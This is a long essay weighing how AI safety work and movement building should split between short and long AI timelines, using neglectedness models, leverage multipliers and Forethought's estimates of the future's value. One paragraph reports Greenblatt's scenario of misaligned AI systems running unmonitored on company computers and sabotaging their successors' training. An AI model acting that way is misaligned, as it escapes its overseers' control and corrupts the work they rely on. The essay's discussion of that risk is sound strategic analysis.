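Suppose that making AI safe takes somewhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years (an invented range), and that each tenfold increase in work within that range adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. A field that will do 1,000 researcher-years of work before the deadline then has a 50% chance, and one that will do 10,000 has a 75% chance. Ten extra researcher-years raise the first field's chance by about 0.11 percentage points and the second's by about 0.011, because the second field does ten times as much work.

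Returns diminish here only because nobody knows where the threshold is, and the further a field has already gone, the smaller the proportion by which one more unit extends its reach. They would diminish even if nobody had picked the easy tasks first. The value of an extra unit is still proportional to 1 ÷ *z* if the even spread is replaced with a Pareto distribution, a standard choice for quantities whose scale is unknown.

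### Work that leaves everyone else's effort unchanged

Cotton-Barratt's first model assumes that what a person does today has no effect on how much others do. The value of an extra unit of work aimed at a scenario is then *p* × *n* ÷ *r*. Here *p* is the probability of the scenario and *r* is the total work, adjusted for relevance, that the problem will have received by the time the world needs a solution. The third term, *n*, is the relevance of work done now compared with work done when AI is close, which allows for what Ord called nearsightedness. Dividing the value of early-scenario work by the value of late-scenario work gives

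*v*(early) ÷ *v*(late) = (*p*(early) ÷ *p*(late)) × (*n*(early) ÷ *n*(late)) × (*r*(late) ÷ *r*(early))

The last ratio is inverted because a larger total makes an extra unit less valuable. Cancelling the ln(*y* ÷ *x*) terms assumes that people are about equally ignorant of the difficulty in both scenarios. An error in this assumption would not matter much. For example, if the plausible difficulties covered six orders of magnitude in one scenario and three in the other, the answer would change by a factor of two.

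Researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, supplied estimates. Their median answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the late problem would receive 10 times the resources. Multiplying these gives

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

An extra unit of work on the early scenario was therefore worth about 3.3 times as much as one on the late scenario, even though the researchers thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely. If the other two medians had stayed the same, early work would have been worth more as long as early arrival was more than one-fifteenth as likely as late arrival.

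### Work that attracts more work

The first model cannot describe movement building, whose whole purpose is to change how much work other people do. The second model goes to the opposite extreme. All of a field's growth comes from the work it has already received, and the growth is exponential until the solution is needed. If *h* is the work done so far, the total after *t* years of growth at rate *g* is *h* × e^(*gt*). Someone who raises *h* by 1% raises the total by 1% at every later date. On a logarithmic curve, 1% more work adds the same chance of success to a large field as to a small one. The growth therefore cancels out:

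d*P*/d*h* = e^(*gt*) ÷ (*h* × e^(*gt*) × ln(*y* ÷ *x*)) = 1 ÷ (*h* × ln(*y* ÷ *x*))

The arrival date has dropped out of the formula, and the comparison becomes

*v*(early) ÷ *v*(late) = (*p*(early) ÷ *p*(late)) × (*h*(late) ÷ *h*(early))

The researchers' median estimate was that the late problem had already received 3 times as much work as the early one. That gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late scenario is now worth about one and a half times as much as work on the early one.

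This reversal is central to a movement builder's decision. At 25% annual growth, an hour invested in the movement becomes 3.05 hours after five years. If the whole field has grown at the same rate, each of those hours does 1/3.05 as much good, so the investment does the same good whether AI arrives at the start or the end of the five years. An hour of direct work doesn't multiply, so it does about a third as much good if AI arrives five years later. The neglect of early scenarios is thus a strong reason to aim direct work at them but, in this model, no reason to aim movement building at them. Someone could consistently aim their research at early arrival and their recruiting at late arrival while holding the same probabilities for both decisions.

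Cotton-Barratt similarly concluded that work on the late problem is useful mainly because it attracts attention and further work, so people should design it with that in mind. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, each of which is deliberately biased in a different direction.

Where a project falls between the two models depends on how much of the field's later growth it causes. People who would have joined AI safety anyway, but joined sooner because of BlueDot's course, add a roughly fixed amount of labour, much as direct work does. People who joined only because of the course fit the second model better, provided they go on to recruit others. When growth comes from outside, for instance from public alarm at a new language model, an extra recruit today has little effect on the field's size in ten years, so the first model fits better.

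The second model also omits the delay between recruiting people and benefiting from their work. This mattered little in 2015, when even the early scenario allowed up to 20 years for recruits to finish their training. If early arrival means 2028, most members of a new student group will be too late to help, regardless of either formula's result.

### A handful of guesses

Few people supplied the numbers behind these results, and they disagreed widely.

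| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early ÷ late | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of work now, early ÷ late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total resources by the deadline, late ÷ early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, late ÷ early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The researchers gave the eight probability estimates after a discussion, so the estimates are not independent. Even so, at least one of the researchers thought early arrival was more likely than late arrival. Each of the other estimates came from five answers given without discussion.

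With the least and most favourable estimates for early work, the first model's result ranges from 0.12 to 153 and the second's from 0.17 to 17. Those are extreme combinations, so a fairer test is to change one input at a time and leave the others at their medians. In the first model, only the lowest estimate of the resource ratio, 1.4, then makes late work the better choice, with a result of 0.46. In the second, two of the five estimates of past work, 6.5 and 10, reverse the conclusion, as does any probability ratio above one third. The case for doing direct work on early scenarios was therefore more robust in 2015 than the case for building a movement for late ones.

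Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that the field should give more attention to scenarios where AI arrives early, but warned that using someone else's estimates might change the recommendation entirely. He was more confident that work on early scenarios and work on later ones did not differ in value by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one would often beat a typical opportunity in the other.

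### The same formulas at 2026 odds

The 0.22 is badly out of date. Cotton-Barratt's early period ends in 2035, and Ord's median of 2038 puts only a little less than half the probability before then. In the blog Multiplier, Levin (2026) defers to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, and puts a 50% chance on the full automation of AI research by March 2031. Early and late arrival are now about equally likely on the first forecast, and early arrival is the likelier on the second, if automated research leads quickly to human-level AI. Setting the probability ratio to 1 and changing nothing else gives

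- first model: 1 × 1.5 × 10 = 15
- second model: 1 × 3 = 3

Early work now comes out ahead in both models, so movement building is no longer a special case. But the other inputs are also more than a decade old, and they haven't all changed in the same direction.

The relevance ratio has probably risen, because researchers can now experiment on language models that may closely resemble the systems in an early scenario, while AI that arrives in the 2050s might work quite differently.

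The resource ratio is harder to judge, because it depends on how far apart the two dates are and how fast the field grows between them. If the total work ever done grows by 10% a year, it will be 2.6 times as large in 2040 as in 2030, and if it grows by 25% a year, it will be 9.3 times as large. For a planner choosing between 2030 and 2040, a ratio close to the old factor of 10 therefore requires a decade of rapid growth.

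The ratio of past work may even have reversed. In 2015 early arrival was a minority concern, and Cotton-Barratt suspected that embarrassment helped keep it that way. If someone gives early AI a 1% chance and spends 20 years preparing for it, then in most of the other 99% of cases it will seem afterwards that there was never any chance, and few people want to risk a career on that. Today, Hassabis and Christiano are among those who take AI by 2030 seriously, and much of the field studies language models, which is work on the early problem. If the early problem has now received three times as much work as the late one, the second model at even odds gives 1 × ⅓, or 0.33, which makes late work three times as valuable as early work. Movement building is again a special case.

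The probability ratio can change within months. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. If that date separates early from late timelines, the odds of early timelines rose from about 0.18 to a little over 0.4, which more than doubles the answer in both models.

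### Whether attention keeps growing

The rapid growth of the AI safety workforce since 2015 supports the third premise. Forethought argues against concentrating on short timelines, but accepts that governments and philanthropists will spend more on the risk of AI takeover if they have longer to notice it, and that the world is then more likely to deal with the risk without the present community's help.

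Growth is likely but not certain, and the uncertainty can greatly affect how much extra work is worth on long timelines. One reply to a question on the forum LessWrong, *How much to optimize for the short timelines scenario*, gives an extreme example. Suppose that, if timelines are long, there is a 50% chance that the field becomes 10,000 times as large and a 50% chance that it stays about the same size. An extra unit of work is then worth about half of what it would be on short timelines, because it keeps its full value if the field doesn't grow. Dividing by the field's average future size, about 5,000 times the present one, would wrongly put its value at a five-thousandth.

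Cotton-Barratt had noted that the calculation should average 1 ÷ *r* rather than *r*, but the 3.3 uses a median. Treating the five estimates of the resource ratio as equally likely futures, with the early total held fixed, gives an average of 1 ÷ *r* that corresponds to a ratio of about 4.6, and lowers the first model's answer from 3.3 to 1.5. Most of this drop comes from the single estimate of 1.4, so a small chance that the world stays uninterested removes much of the advantage of early work.

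In a 2020 LessWrong discussion, *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, one contributor guessed that AI safety would be most neglected on short timelines and on very long ones. On very long timelines, there would have been an "AI winter", a period when progress stalls and funding falls, and people would have stopped thinking about the subject. A scenario in the 2060s would then be more like an early one than a simple growth curve suggests.

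Even if the community does not grow, a late scenario allows more years of work. The LessWrong reply compares 60 years of effort with 15 years by an equally small community. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit of work is four times as valuable in the shorter case. This advantage disappears if only work done in the last ten years before AGI matters much, since both scenarios include those ten years. Someone who believes that research on today's models will be useless for later ones therefore cannot rely on this part of the neglectedness argument.

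In the second model, slower growth weakens the case for prioritising the late scenario. Ord's essay for the Global Priorities Project recognised that a movement can run out of people who are easy to reach. Once it does, a recruit who joined early has only helped it reach that point sooner. The 1% advantage that the model carries forward indefinitely instead fades, which removes much of the reason to prefer recruiting for the late scenario. Cotton-Barratt conceded that the assumption of uninterrupted exponential growth was probably unrealistic and that it favoured late work.

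### Whether success is logarithmic in effort

The results of both models depend heavily on the logarithm, as Cotton-Barratt also pointed out. Replacing it in the first model, while keeping the median inputs from 2015, shows how much.

| If the chance of success rises with... | An extra unit is worth... | Early ÷ late |
|---|---|---|
| Total work | The same at any total | 0.33 |
| The square root of total work | 1 ÷ √*r* | 1.04 |
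| The logarithm of total work | 1 ÷ *r* | 3.3 |

Returns still diminish in the square-root case, but only enough to make the two scenarios equal. The case for early scenarios therefore requires returns to diminish faster than that, not just for the hundredth researcher to add less than the tenth.

Some work has nearly constant returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of clearing a huge pile of rubbish from a back garden, where the cost is roughly proportional to the amount of rubbish. Parts of AI safety may be like this. If every data centre needs a security inspection, the five-hundredth inspection costs about as much as the fiftieth and might do about as much good.

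Other work has increasing returns. A bill that needs 100 votes gains nothing from its first 50 supporters unless another 50 follow, so an extra supporter is worth most to a campaign that is already close to winning. *Concave and convex altruism* argues that the usual preference for neglected causes does not hold in such cases. In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi criticizes the assumption of diminishing returns more broadly, arguing that it poorly fits interventions that try to change large institutions. Much movement building has that aim.

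Cotton-Barratt's earlier article partly answers this objection by listing political lobbying among the problems to which the logarithmic model might apply. Every campaign has a threshold, but if nobody knows whether success requires ten people or ten thousand, the expected returns still diminish. The objection is strongest when campaigners know roughly how much support they need, which is plausible for a legislative vote next spring but much less so for a treaty on superintelligence.

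*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* describes another exception that matters for early scenarios. Some problems combine a part of unknown difficulty with a predictable amount of unavoidable routine work, say 1,000 units. Until a field has done most of that work, its chance of success is close to zero and an extra unit barely changes it. If making AI safe requires testing agencies with trained staff and legal powers, an early scenario might end before anyone has finished setting them up. Little total effort would then be a sign that the scenario is hopeless, not that an extra unit would do unusual good there.

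### Whether the two problems are separate

Both models assume that the early and late problems each have their own workforce and body of results. Cotton-Barratt called this unrealistic for the second model and was unsure which way it biased the answer. The direction of the bias depends on how well work transfers between the two problems.

Suppose each unit of work aimed at early arrival also counts as *f* units of work on the late problem, with no transfer in the other direction. In the second model, the 2015 ratio rises from 0.66 to 0.66 + *f*, so early work is more valuable if a little more than a third of it carries over. If half of all work transfers in both directions, the ratio is (0.66 + 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.66 × 0.5), or about 0.87, and late work remains slightly more valuable. The same two-way transfer reduces the first model's ratio from 3.3 to about 1.4.

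People trained for short timelines seem more likely than their research results to remain useful if AI arrives later. Forethought observes that direct work for short timelines builds a research community that could turn to other problems if AI takes longer. A fellow who trains in 2027 to study current models can keep working into the 2040s, though some of what they learned will be obsolete. A school pupil recruited in 2027, however, can't do anything about AI that arrives in 2028. This favours programmes that train people quickly, which can help on either timeline, over those that introduce children to the subject, which help almost only if AI arrives late.

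Competition between the two kinds of work reduces this advantage. Early and late projects draw on the same experienced mentors, managers and donors, so a fellowship that expands to prepare for 2028 may take staff who would otherwise have worked on projects for 2040. If the field's growth depends more on those people than on the number of newcomers, some of the growth in one kind of work comes at the expense of the other, and the 1% gain assumed in the second model is too large.

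## Leverage and the current case for short timelines

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives several reasons besides neglectedness why effort might do more good if transformative AI comes early. In the spring of 2026 he gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He agreed with much of Ord's argument for broad timelines but still thought that most people should focus on short ones. Since he put half of his probability after early 2031, that advice depends heavily on leverage.

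### Known actors, higher risk and concrete problems

If dangerous AI arrives in 2028, people can already name most of the companies, countries and politicians likely to matter, and they know roughly how developers will build it. In Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, Trevor Levin of Coefficient Giving says this makes the work more tractable, because people can target their efforts more precisely. By 2035, Ord writes, the United States will have held two more presidential elections, a burst bubble may have destroyed today's leading AI companies, and China may lead in chips because export controls pushed it to build its own industry. The techniques could change as much as the politics, since large language models did not exist nine years ago.

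But knowing who the actors are does not make them easy to influence. The near future may also be less predictable than it looks, given that METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised even Kokotajlo.

Greenblatt also thinks that short timelines are riskier and that most interventions achieve more in riskier worlds. A 5% chance of an AI catastrophe can be reduced by at most five percentage points, while a 50% chance leaves room for a reduction ten times as large. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the safety community seemed to have focused too much on overly optimistic worlds, when much of the risk is in desperate ones.

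This argument works only if a project can remove a similar share of the risk on short and long timelines. Suppose the risk is 50% on short timelines and 20% on long ones (invented figures). A project that removes a tenth of the risk lowers it by five percentage points on short timelines and two on long ones. If the project has time to remove only a fiftieth of the risk on short timelines, it lowers the risk by one point there and still by two on long timelines. Mowshowitz wrote in November that he had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. If that is right, the best projects for the very shortest timelines may be those that gain time. Lifland and colleagues accordingly call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Forethought separately objects that preventing a takeover is worth less if the future that follows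 is worse.

Greenblatt's remaining reason is psychological. He expects people to think better in "near mode", the practical, detailed way they think about things close at hand, than in the more abstract way they think about the distant future. Someone preparing for 2028 has to decide which official to call this month. However, urgency also biases people towards hasty decisions and too much attention to the week's AI news. Ord advises people who take long timelines seriously to follow that news less. One person who replied to Greenblatt complained that AI companies use the expectation of imminent AI to justify advancing the frontier themselves. Organisers can also get much of the benefit of near mode on any timeline, because a student group that opens next September has plenty of concrete problems to solve now.

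### When the important decisions come

Most forecasters predict when AI will reach some level of ability. Levin proposes asking when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI's effects on the world. People have probably made some of these decisions already. Others will come shortly before or after someone develops an AI that could cause human extinction. If humanity survives that period, it will still have to decide how to use what AI can do. Levin therefore treats the importance of decisions as spread over time rather than concentrated at a single deadline.

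Greenblatt's estimates of decision importance are weighted noticeably later than his capability forecasts. He puts only 40% of decision importance before 2033 and another 40% after 2036.

Levin then adjusts these figures for leverage. He assumes that effort does three times as much good before 2029 as in 2029–2036, and a third as much after 2036. He multiplies each period's importance by its leverage, then rescales the products from a total of 103.3 to 100%. He calls the result the DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

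| Period | Decision importance | Multiplier | Product | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13.3 | 13% |

With the adjustment, the years after 2036 go from having the most weight to having the least, and the years before 2029 now have more than three times as much weight as they do.

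Levin warns that the multipliers are quite possibly "totally wrong". He crudely adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in Coefficient Giving's 2024 internal survey, and he finds the arguments for higher ratios about as good as those for lower ones. At the time of the survey, "before 2029" could also mean almost five years of work, but only about two years are left, which rules out some of the projects that could have used that leverage.

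Another difficulty is that Levin describes the multipliers as applying to worlds with early or late timelines, whereas Greenblatt's importance figures apply to dates. Suppose that transformative AI arrives in 2034 but a law passed in 2027 strongly affects what happens. Work on that law gets the threefold multiplier even though the timeline is not short. Neglectedness can justify the multiplier, since fewer people will have worked on the problem by 2027 whatever happens later, but the greater danger of short timelines cannot justify it in this case.

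### The master's degree

Levin gives the example of someone choosing between a master's degree in public policy, from January 2027 to December 2028, and an entry-level policy job. The degree would make the person 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that.

If the person simply assumes that transformative AI will arrive at the end of 2033, the options tie. Seven years of work without the degree are worth 7, and five years with it are worth 5 × 1.4 = 7. On a distribution of arrival dates, Levin finds that the degree barely wins. Decision importance helps it further, because the years it improves matter more than the years it uses up. Over the period to 2036, the calculation is

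- without the degree: 15 + 25 + 20 = 60
- with the degree: 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63

Leverage reverses the answer. With the adjusted weights, going straight to work is worth 87 and taking the degree is worth 61.

This result depends much less on the survey than it first appears. The degree loses 15 points of importance before 2029 and gains 40% of the next 45, which is 18. Going straight to work is therefore better whenever the early multiplier is above 18 ÷ 15, or 1.2. With Levin's multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double the person's effectiveness to be an equally good choice.

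Levin does not advise everyone to avoid degrees or other long-term investments, though he says he probably won't return to his own master's after a four-year leave of absence. He is also unsure whether the field's current division of effort differs much from the one his weights imply.

### Programmes that pay off later

Movement builders can use the same weights by adding up those for the periods when a programme's members will be contributing. The percentages below are new calculations from Levin's inputs, not results he published. They assume that members contribute at a steady rate once they start, and that decision importance before 2029 is spread evenly over the 25 months from December 2026. The last column shows how much more valuable each programme's yearly contribution must be to match a project that starts helping at once.

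| Members start contributing | Unadjusted weight kept | Adjusted weight kept | Times as valuable to break even, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 96% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Start of 2029 | 85% | 56% | 1.8 |
| Start of 2033 | 60% | 32% | 3.1 |
| Start of 2037 | 40% | 13% | 7.8 |

The first row could be an effort to recruit experienced people who can start work within six months, which loses little weight even after the adjustment for leverage. The last two rows are closer to undergraduate and school outreach, and the adjustment reduces their weight far more. Without it, a school programme whose members begin work in 2037 would keep 40% of its weight, so someone who considered only when decisions will be made might still fund it. With the adjustment, the programme would need to be almost eight times as good each year as the immediate alternative.

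These figures also depend on a distribution that may be out of date, because Greenblatt's forecast came months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that assessment, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues also give earlier dates than Greenblatt's, even for a more demanding milestone than automated AI research.

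For comparison, suppose that 35% of decision importance falls before 2029, 30% in 2029–2032, 15% in 2033–2036 and 20% later. This earlier distribution is invented, as are the mild and strong multipliers in the table. Each cell shows the share of the weight that a programme keeps.

| Multipliers for the four periods | Greenblatt's importance, start in 2029 | Greenblatt's importance, start in 2033 | Earlier importance, start in 2029 | Earlier importance, start in 2033 |
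|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: 1, 1, 1, 1 | 85% | 60% | 65% | 35% |
| Mild: 1.5, 1, 1, ⅔ | 76% | 50% | 53% | 26% |
| Levin's: 3, 1, 1, ⅓ | 56% | 32% | 33% | 14% |
| Strong: 5, 1, 1, ⅕ | 41% | 22% | 22% | 8% |

Moving to the earlier distribution removes nearly half the weight of a programme that starts contributing in 2033, and so does applying Levin's multipliers to the original distribution. Together the two changes leave 14%, so the programme must be about seven times as good as an immediate one to match it. The programme that starts in 2029 keeps at least a third of its weight in every case except the strong multipliers with the earlier distribution. One third is enough if its yearly contribution is three times as valuable as that of an immediate programme.

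The difference between 56% and 33% is too large for organisers to ignore, but a difference of a few points means very little. Greenblatt called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable" when he revised his forecast for Redwood Research. Mowshowitz thinks the recent shift towards shorter timelines is in the right direction, but he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as their baseline. If he is right, the best estimate may lie between the two distributions.

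### Whether recruitment deserves the same multiplier

The arguments for a higher early multiplier mostly concern work that acts directly on the problem. A researcher who tests a model in 2028 benefits from working on a neglected problem with familiar technology. Recruiting in 2027 gets this benefit only if it leads to useful work before 2029. The calculations above account for that delay by applying the multiplier for the period when recruits do the work, not when they were recruited.

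They do not allow for recruits who bring in more recruits. If a programme's members supply 25% more labour each year, the total triples in about five years. That is roughly the gap between the midpoint of the period before 2029 (the end of 2027) and that of 2029–2036 (the start of 2033). The growth therefore cancels the fall in Levin's multiplier from 3 to 1, much as it cancelled neglectedness in Cotton-Barratt's second model. For such a programme, the unadjusted figures of 85% and 60% are the better guide. At 10% annual growth, labour increases about 1.6-fold over the same five years, which reduces the effective early multiplier to about 1.9 and puts the answer between the table's mild row and Levin's.

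Few organisers can count on 25% growth for a decade, and the rest should use something closer to Levin's multipliers. The same goes for programmes that only bring forward the careers of people who would have joined anyway.

Flexibility is another reason to use a smaller multiplier for people than for research. Levin notes that a master's degree is less valuable on longer timelines because AI will receive more attention, but is still quite useful if AI does not arrive before 2029. Research aimed at long timelines also requires the researcher to guess what AI development will look like by then. A recruit is more like the degree, since people can change what they work on.

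For experienced recruits, Levin's early multiplier might be too low. Forethought expects short timelines to bring a shortage of talent rather than money, and to leave little time to train new researchers. Persuading one capable official or engineer to start safety work in early 2027 could be worth more than adding another student to a five-year programme. The recruiter also has to consider what that person would otherwise have done, because moving someone from one useful safety job to another does not relieve the shortage.

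### Influence after AI research is automated

Greenblatt's figures put 60% of decision importance after 2032. If full automation of AI research keeps arriving at the rate implied by his 25% and 50% dates, the chance that it won't have happened by the start of 2033 is only about 37%. If each possible timeline has the same total importance, worlds without automation by then account for at most 37 of the 60 percentage points, even if all their important decisions are still ahead. At least 23 points must therefore come from worlds where people are still making important decisions after AI systems have taken over AI research.

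One reason to expect such decisions is that automated research might not lead to superintelligence at once. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) explains that faster arrival of automation and an explosive acceleration afterwards are separate claims. The acceleration requires a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which produces more effective research and therefore still better AI. METR's findings made Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, moderately more confident in that loop because extra labour had apparently sped up progress without causing a shortage of computing power for experiments, contrary to the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument. But the shortage could still appear later, and some useful algorithms might work only when companies train much larger models. Davidson considered an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

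In a 2025 interview, Greenblatt gave a wide range for how fast AI might progress after full automation. His median estimate was roughly four or five years' worth of progress within a year, perhaps most of it in the first six months. In his slow case, the 25th percentile, progress might be barely faster than before. A government adviser recruited in 2028 could have years to use their training in the slow case but only months in a fast one. Greenblatt recommended that some people build skills and take positions where they could provide technical expertise, so they would be ready when the situation became more extreme.

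However, people might lose control before they realise it. Greenblatt described how misaligned AI systems could run unmonitored on a company's own computers and sabotage the training of their successors, while staff no longer even knew which code was running. Mowshowitz distinguishes the date when AI takes over research from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer affect the outcome. Mowshowitz thinks it is possible but unlikely that humanity will pass this point during 2027.

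A recruiter who expects human influence to end as soon as AI research is fully automated should use the chance that automation has not yet happened instead of Greenblatt's decision importance. Before adjusting for leverage, a programme whose members start contributing in 2029 has about a 71% chance of being in time, and one whose members start in 2033 has about a 37% chance. The corresponding shares of decision importance were 85% and 60%, so the later programme depends much more on people still having influence after automation.

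## The value of the future and the case for medium and long timelines

Greenblatt's reasons for favouring early scenarios mostly concern how much a unit of effort lowers the risk of AI takeover. They leave out how good the future would be if humanity stayed in control. In a January 2026 note for Forethought, the researchers William MacAskill and Mia Taylor try to fill this gap by comparing three dates by which AI research might be fully automated. They tentatively conclude that preventing a takeover is worth most in the middle scenario.

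| | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | One of today's leading American companies | Probably the United States, but perhaps a new company or a government project; possibly China | The United States or China, about equally likely |
| State of the world | Much like today, with little use of AI outside software and no binding international agreements | A decade's experience with AI at today's level or higher, perhaps interrupted by an AI winter | AI long established throughout the economy |
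| Progress after automation | Probably very fast, driven by better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |

### Two kinds of impact

Forethought distinguishes takeover impact from trajectory impact. Takeover impact comes from lowering the risk of AI takeover, and its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future this saves. Trajectory impact comes from improving the futures in which no takeover happens, for example by making it harder for a small group to seize power with the help of AI. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

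A footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, puts both into one formula for a given timeline:

Δ*EV* = (*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

*P* is the chance of avoiding AI takeover, and *K* is the value of the future if humanity avoids it. *K* is on a scale where 0 is the value of a future after AI takeover and 1 is the value of the best achievable future. The subscript b marks the values without the project, and x marks the values with it. The first term is takeover impact and the second is trajectory impact, and many real projects have both.

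Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% (an invented figure) and *K* is 0.21, Taylor's estimate for 2027. A project that raises the chance by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.21 = 0.0021. A project that leaves the chance unchanged but raises *K* by 0.01 adds 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. With MacAskill's estimate of 0.044 for *K*, the first project adds only 0.00044, while the second still adds 0.006. Someone who expects little from the future by default therefore has more reason to work on improving it, unless improvements are correspondingly harder to achieve.

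### Why later arrival could be better or worse

The main advantage of AI arriving later is that it would probably improve more slowly once it could do its own research. AI could accelerate its own progress through three feedback loops: writing better software, designing better chips and expanding chip production. Better software takes effect fastest and is probably the easiest to automate, so an early acceleration is likely to come from software. Also, if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AI will both arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards.

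Slower progress would give institutions more warning of each problem and more time to find solutions using AI systems that humans still control. Forethought expects this to help most with dangers that nearly everyone wants to prevent, such as pandemics and war. It would help less against the concentration of power, and even less against damage to public reasoning or people's values.

If advanced AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, there will also be 8 to 18 more years of progress in fields such as philosophy and the design of institutions. The spread of AI through society in the meantime could improve government decisions and defences against disease, but it could also help people produce misinformation or biological weapons. MacAskill and Taylor weakly expect the benefits to outweigh the harms.

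However, China is more likely to lead if AI arrives late. It will have had time to make advanced chips at home, and a late acceleration would depend more on expanding industrial production, which China may do faster than the United States. According to the note, this would be a serious loss because extreme concentration of power is much more likely if China leads.

If advanced AI arrives later, the world also spends more years in a dangerous period. AI might make engineered pandemics easier well before more advanced systems can prevent them, and great powers might be especially likely to fight while they are competing to build superintelligence. A shorter wait is safer if the risk in each of these years is high.

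### The two sets of estimates

MacAskill and Taylor each estimated *K* by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on humanity having avoided AI takeover and every failure in the rows above its own.

| Chance of... | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly all resources by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
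| Avoiding other catastrophes, mainly war and pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough of the people in power having good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between value systems | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product, recalculated | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

"Good enough" in the third row means values that careful reflection would turn into near-best ones. The fourth row covers cases where people lock in their values too early, where highly persuasive ideologies corrupt those values, and where groups with different values fail to reach agreements that would suit them all.

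Neither published total for 2045 matches the product of its factors. Taylor's factors multiply to 0.157, but Forethought printed 0.14. The note therefore values the 2035 future at 1.93 times the 2045 one, but Taylor's factors imply about 1.75. MacAskill's factors multiply to 0.042, slightly less than the printed 0.043. Neither correction changes the order of the three dates.

The comparison between 2027 and 2035 matters more for decisions today. The future in the 2035 scenario is 1.29 times as valuable as in the 2027 scenario by Taylor's published totals, and 1.54 times by MacAskill's. If the two scenarios were equally likely, a person who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do the same good.

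Most of this difference comes from the two rows that are hardest to estimate. Counting only the first two rows, the 2035 future is 4% more valuable than the 2027 one on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's. Taylor calls the numbers for values and reflection "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was particularly unsure about reflection.

The third and fourth rows matter so much because the model counts only near-best futures. It assigns no value to a free and prosperous world whose inhabitants never reach the best values. For someone who thinks such a world has most of the value of the best one, those rows matter little and the adjustment almost disappears.

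The assumption about China has less effect than one might expect. Taylor gives China a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of decisive dominance in the three scenarios, and puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China dominates. If the United States dominates, Taylor puts the risk of a coup at 22%, 10% and 7%. If a dominant China carried the same risk as a dominant United States, Taylor's totals would become about 0.22, 0.31 and 0.20, so 2035 would still come first and 2045 last. This calculation changes only the first row, though, and MacAskill's doubts about China also strongly affect the third.

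MacAskill and Taylor had expected the future to be more valuable on longer timelines, because short ones seemed so chaotic, but they changed their minds while making the estimates. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They think their numbers matter less than the need to count the value of the future.

In the earlier example illustrating Greenblatt's argument about risk, a project that removed a tenth of the risk had a 2.5-fold advantage on short timelines. If the long timeline is 2035, the adjustment reduces that advantage to about 1.9-fold on Taylor's estimates and 1.6-fold on MacAskill's, which still favors short timelines. An error in estimating how much risk the project can remove in the time available would matter more than the adjustment.

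### Which resources suit which scenario

Forethought concludes that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should concentrate on the early scenarios when they work on takeover risk, because they can plausibly achieve at least the extra 30–50% of risk reduction that makes this worthwhile. It concludes that funders should aim closer to 2035, because new organisations need time before they can spend tens of billions of dollars well. A slower acceleration might also let funders hire AI systems as researchers, an idea that MacAskill and Taylor discussed again in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026).

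Movement builders are closer to funders than to researchers in this respect, unless they recruit experienced people who can start work within months.

The advice for direct workers was also easier to follow in January 2026, when almost two years remained before the end of 2027. Only about 13 months remain now, so a two-year project that made sense for the earliest scenario then would finish too late if it started today.

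### Work on improving the future

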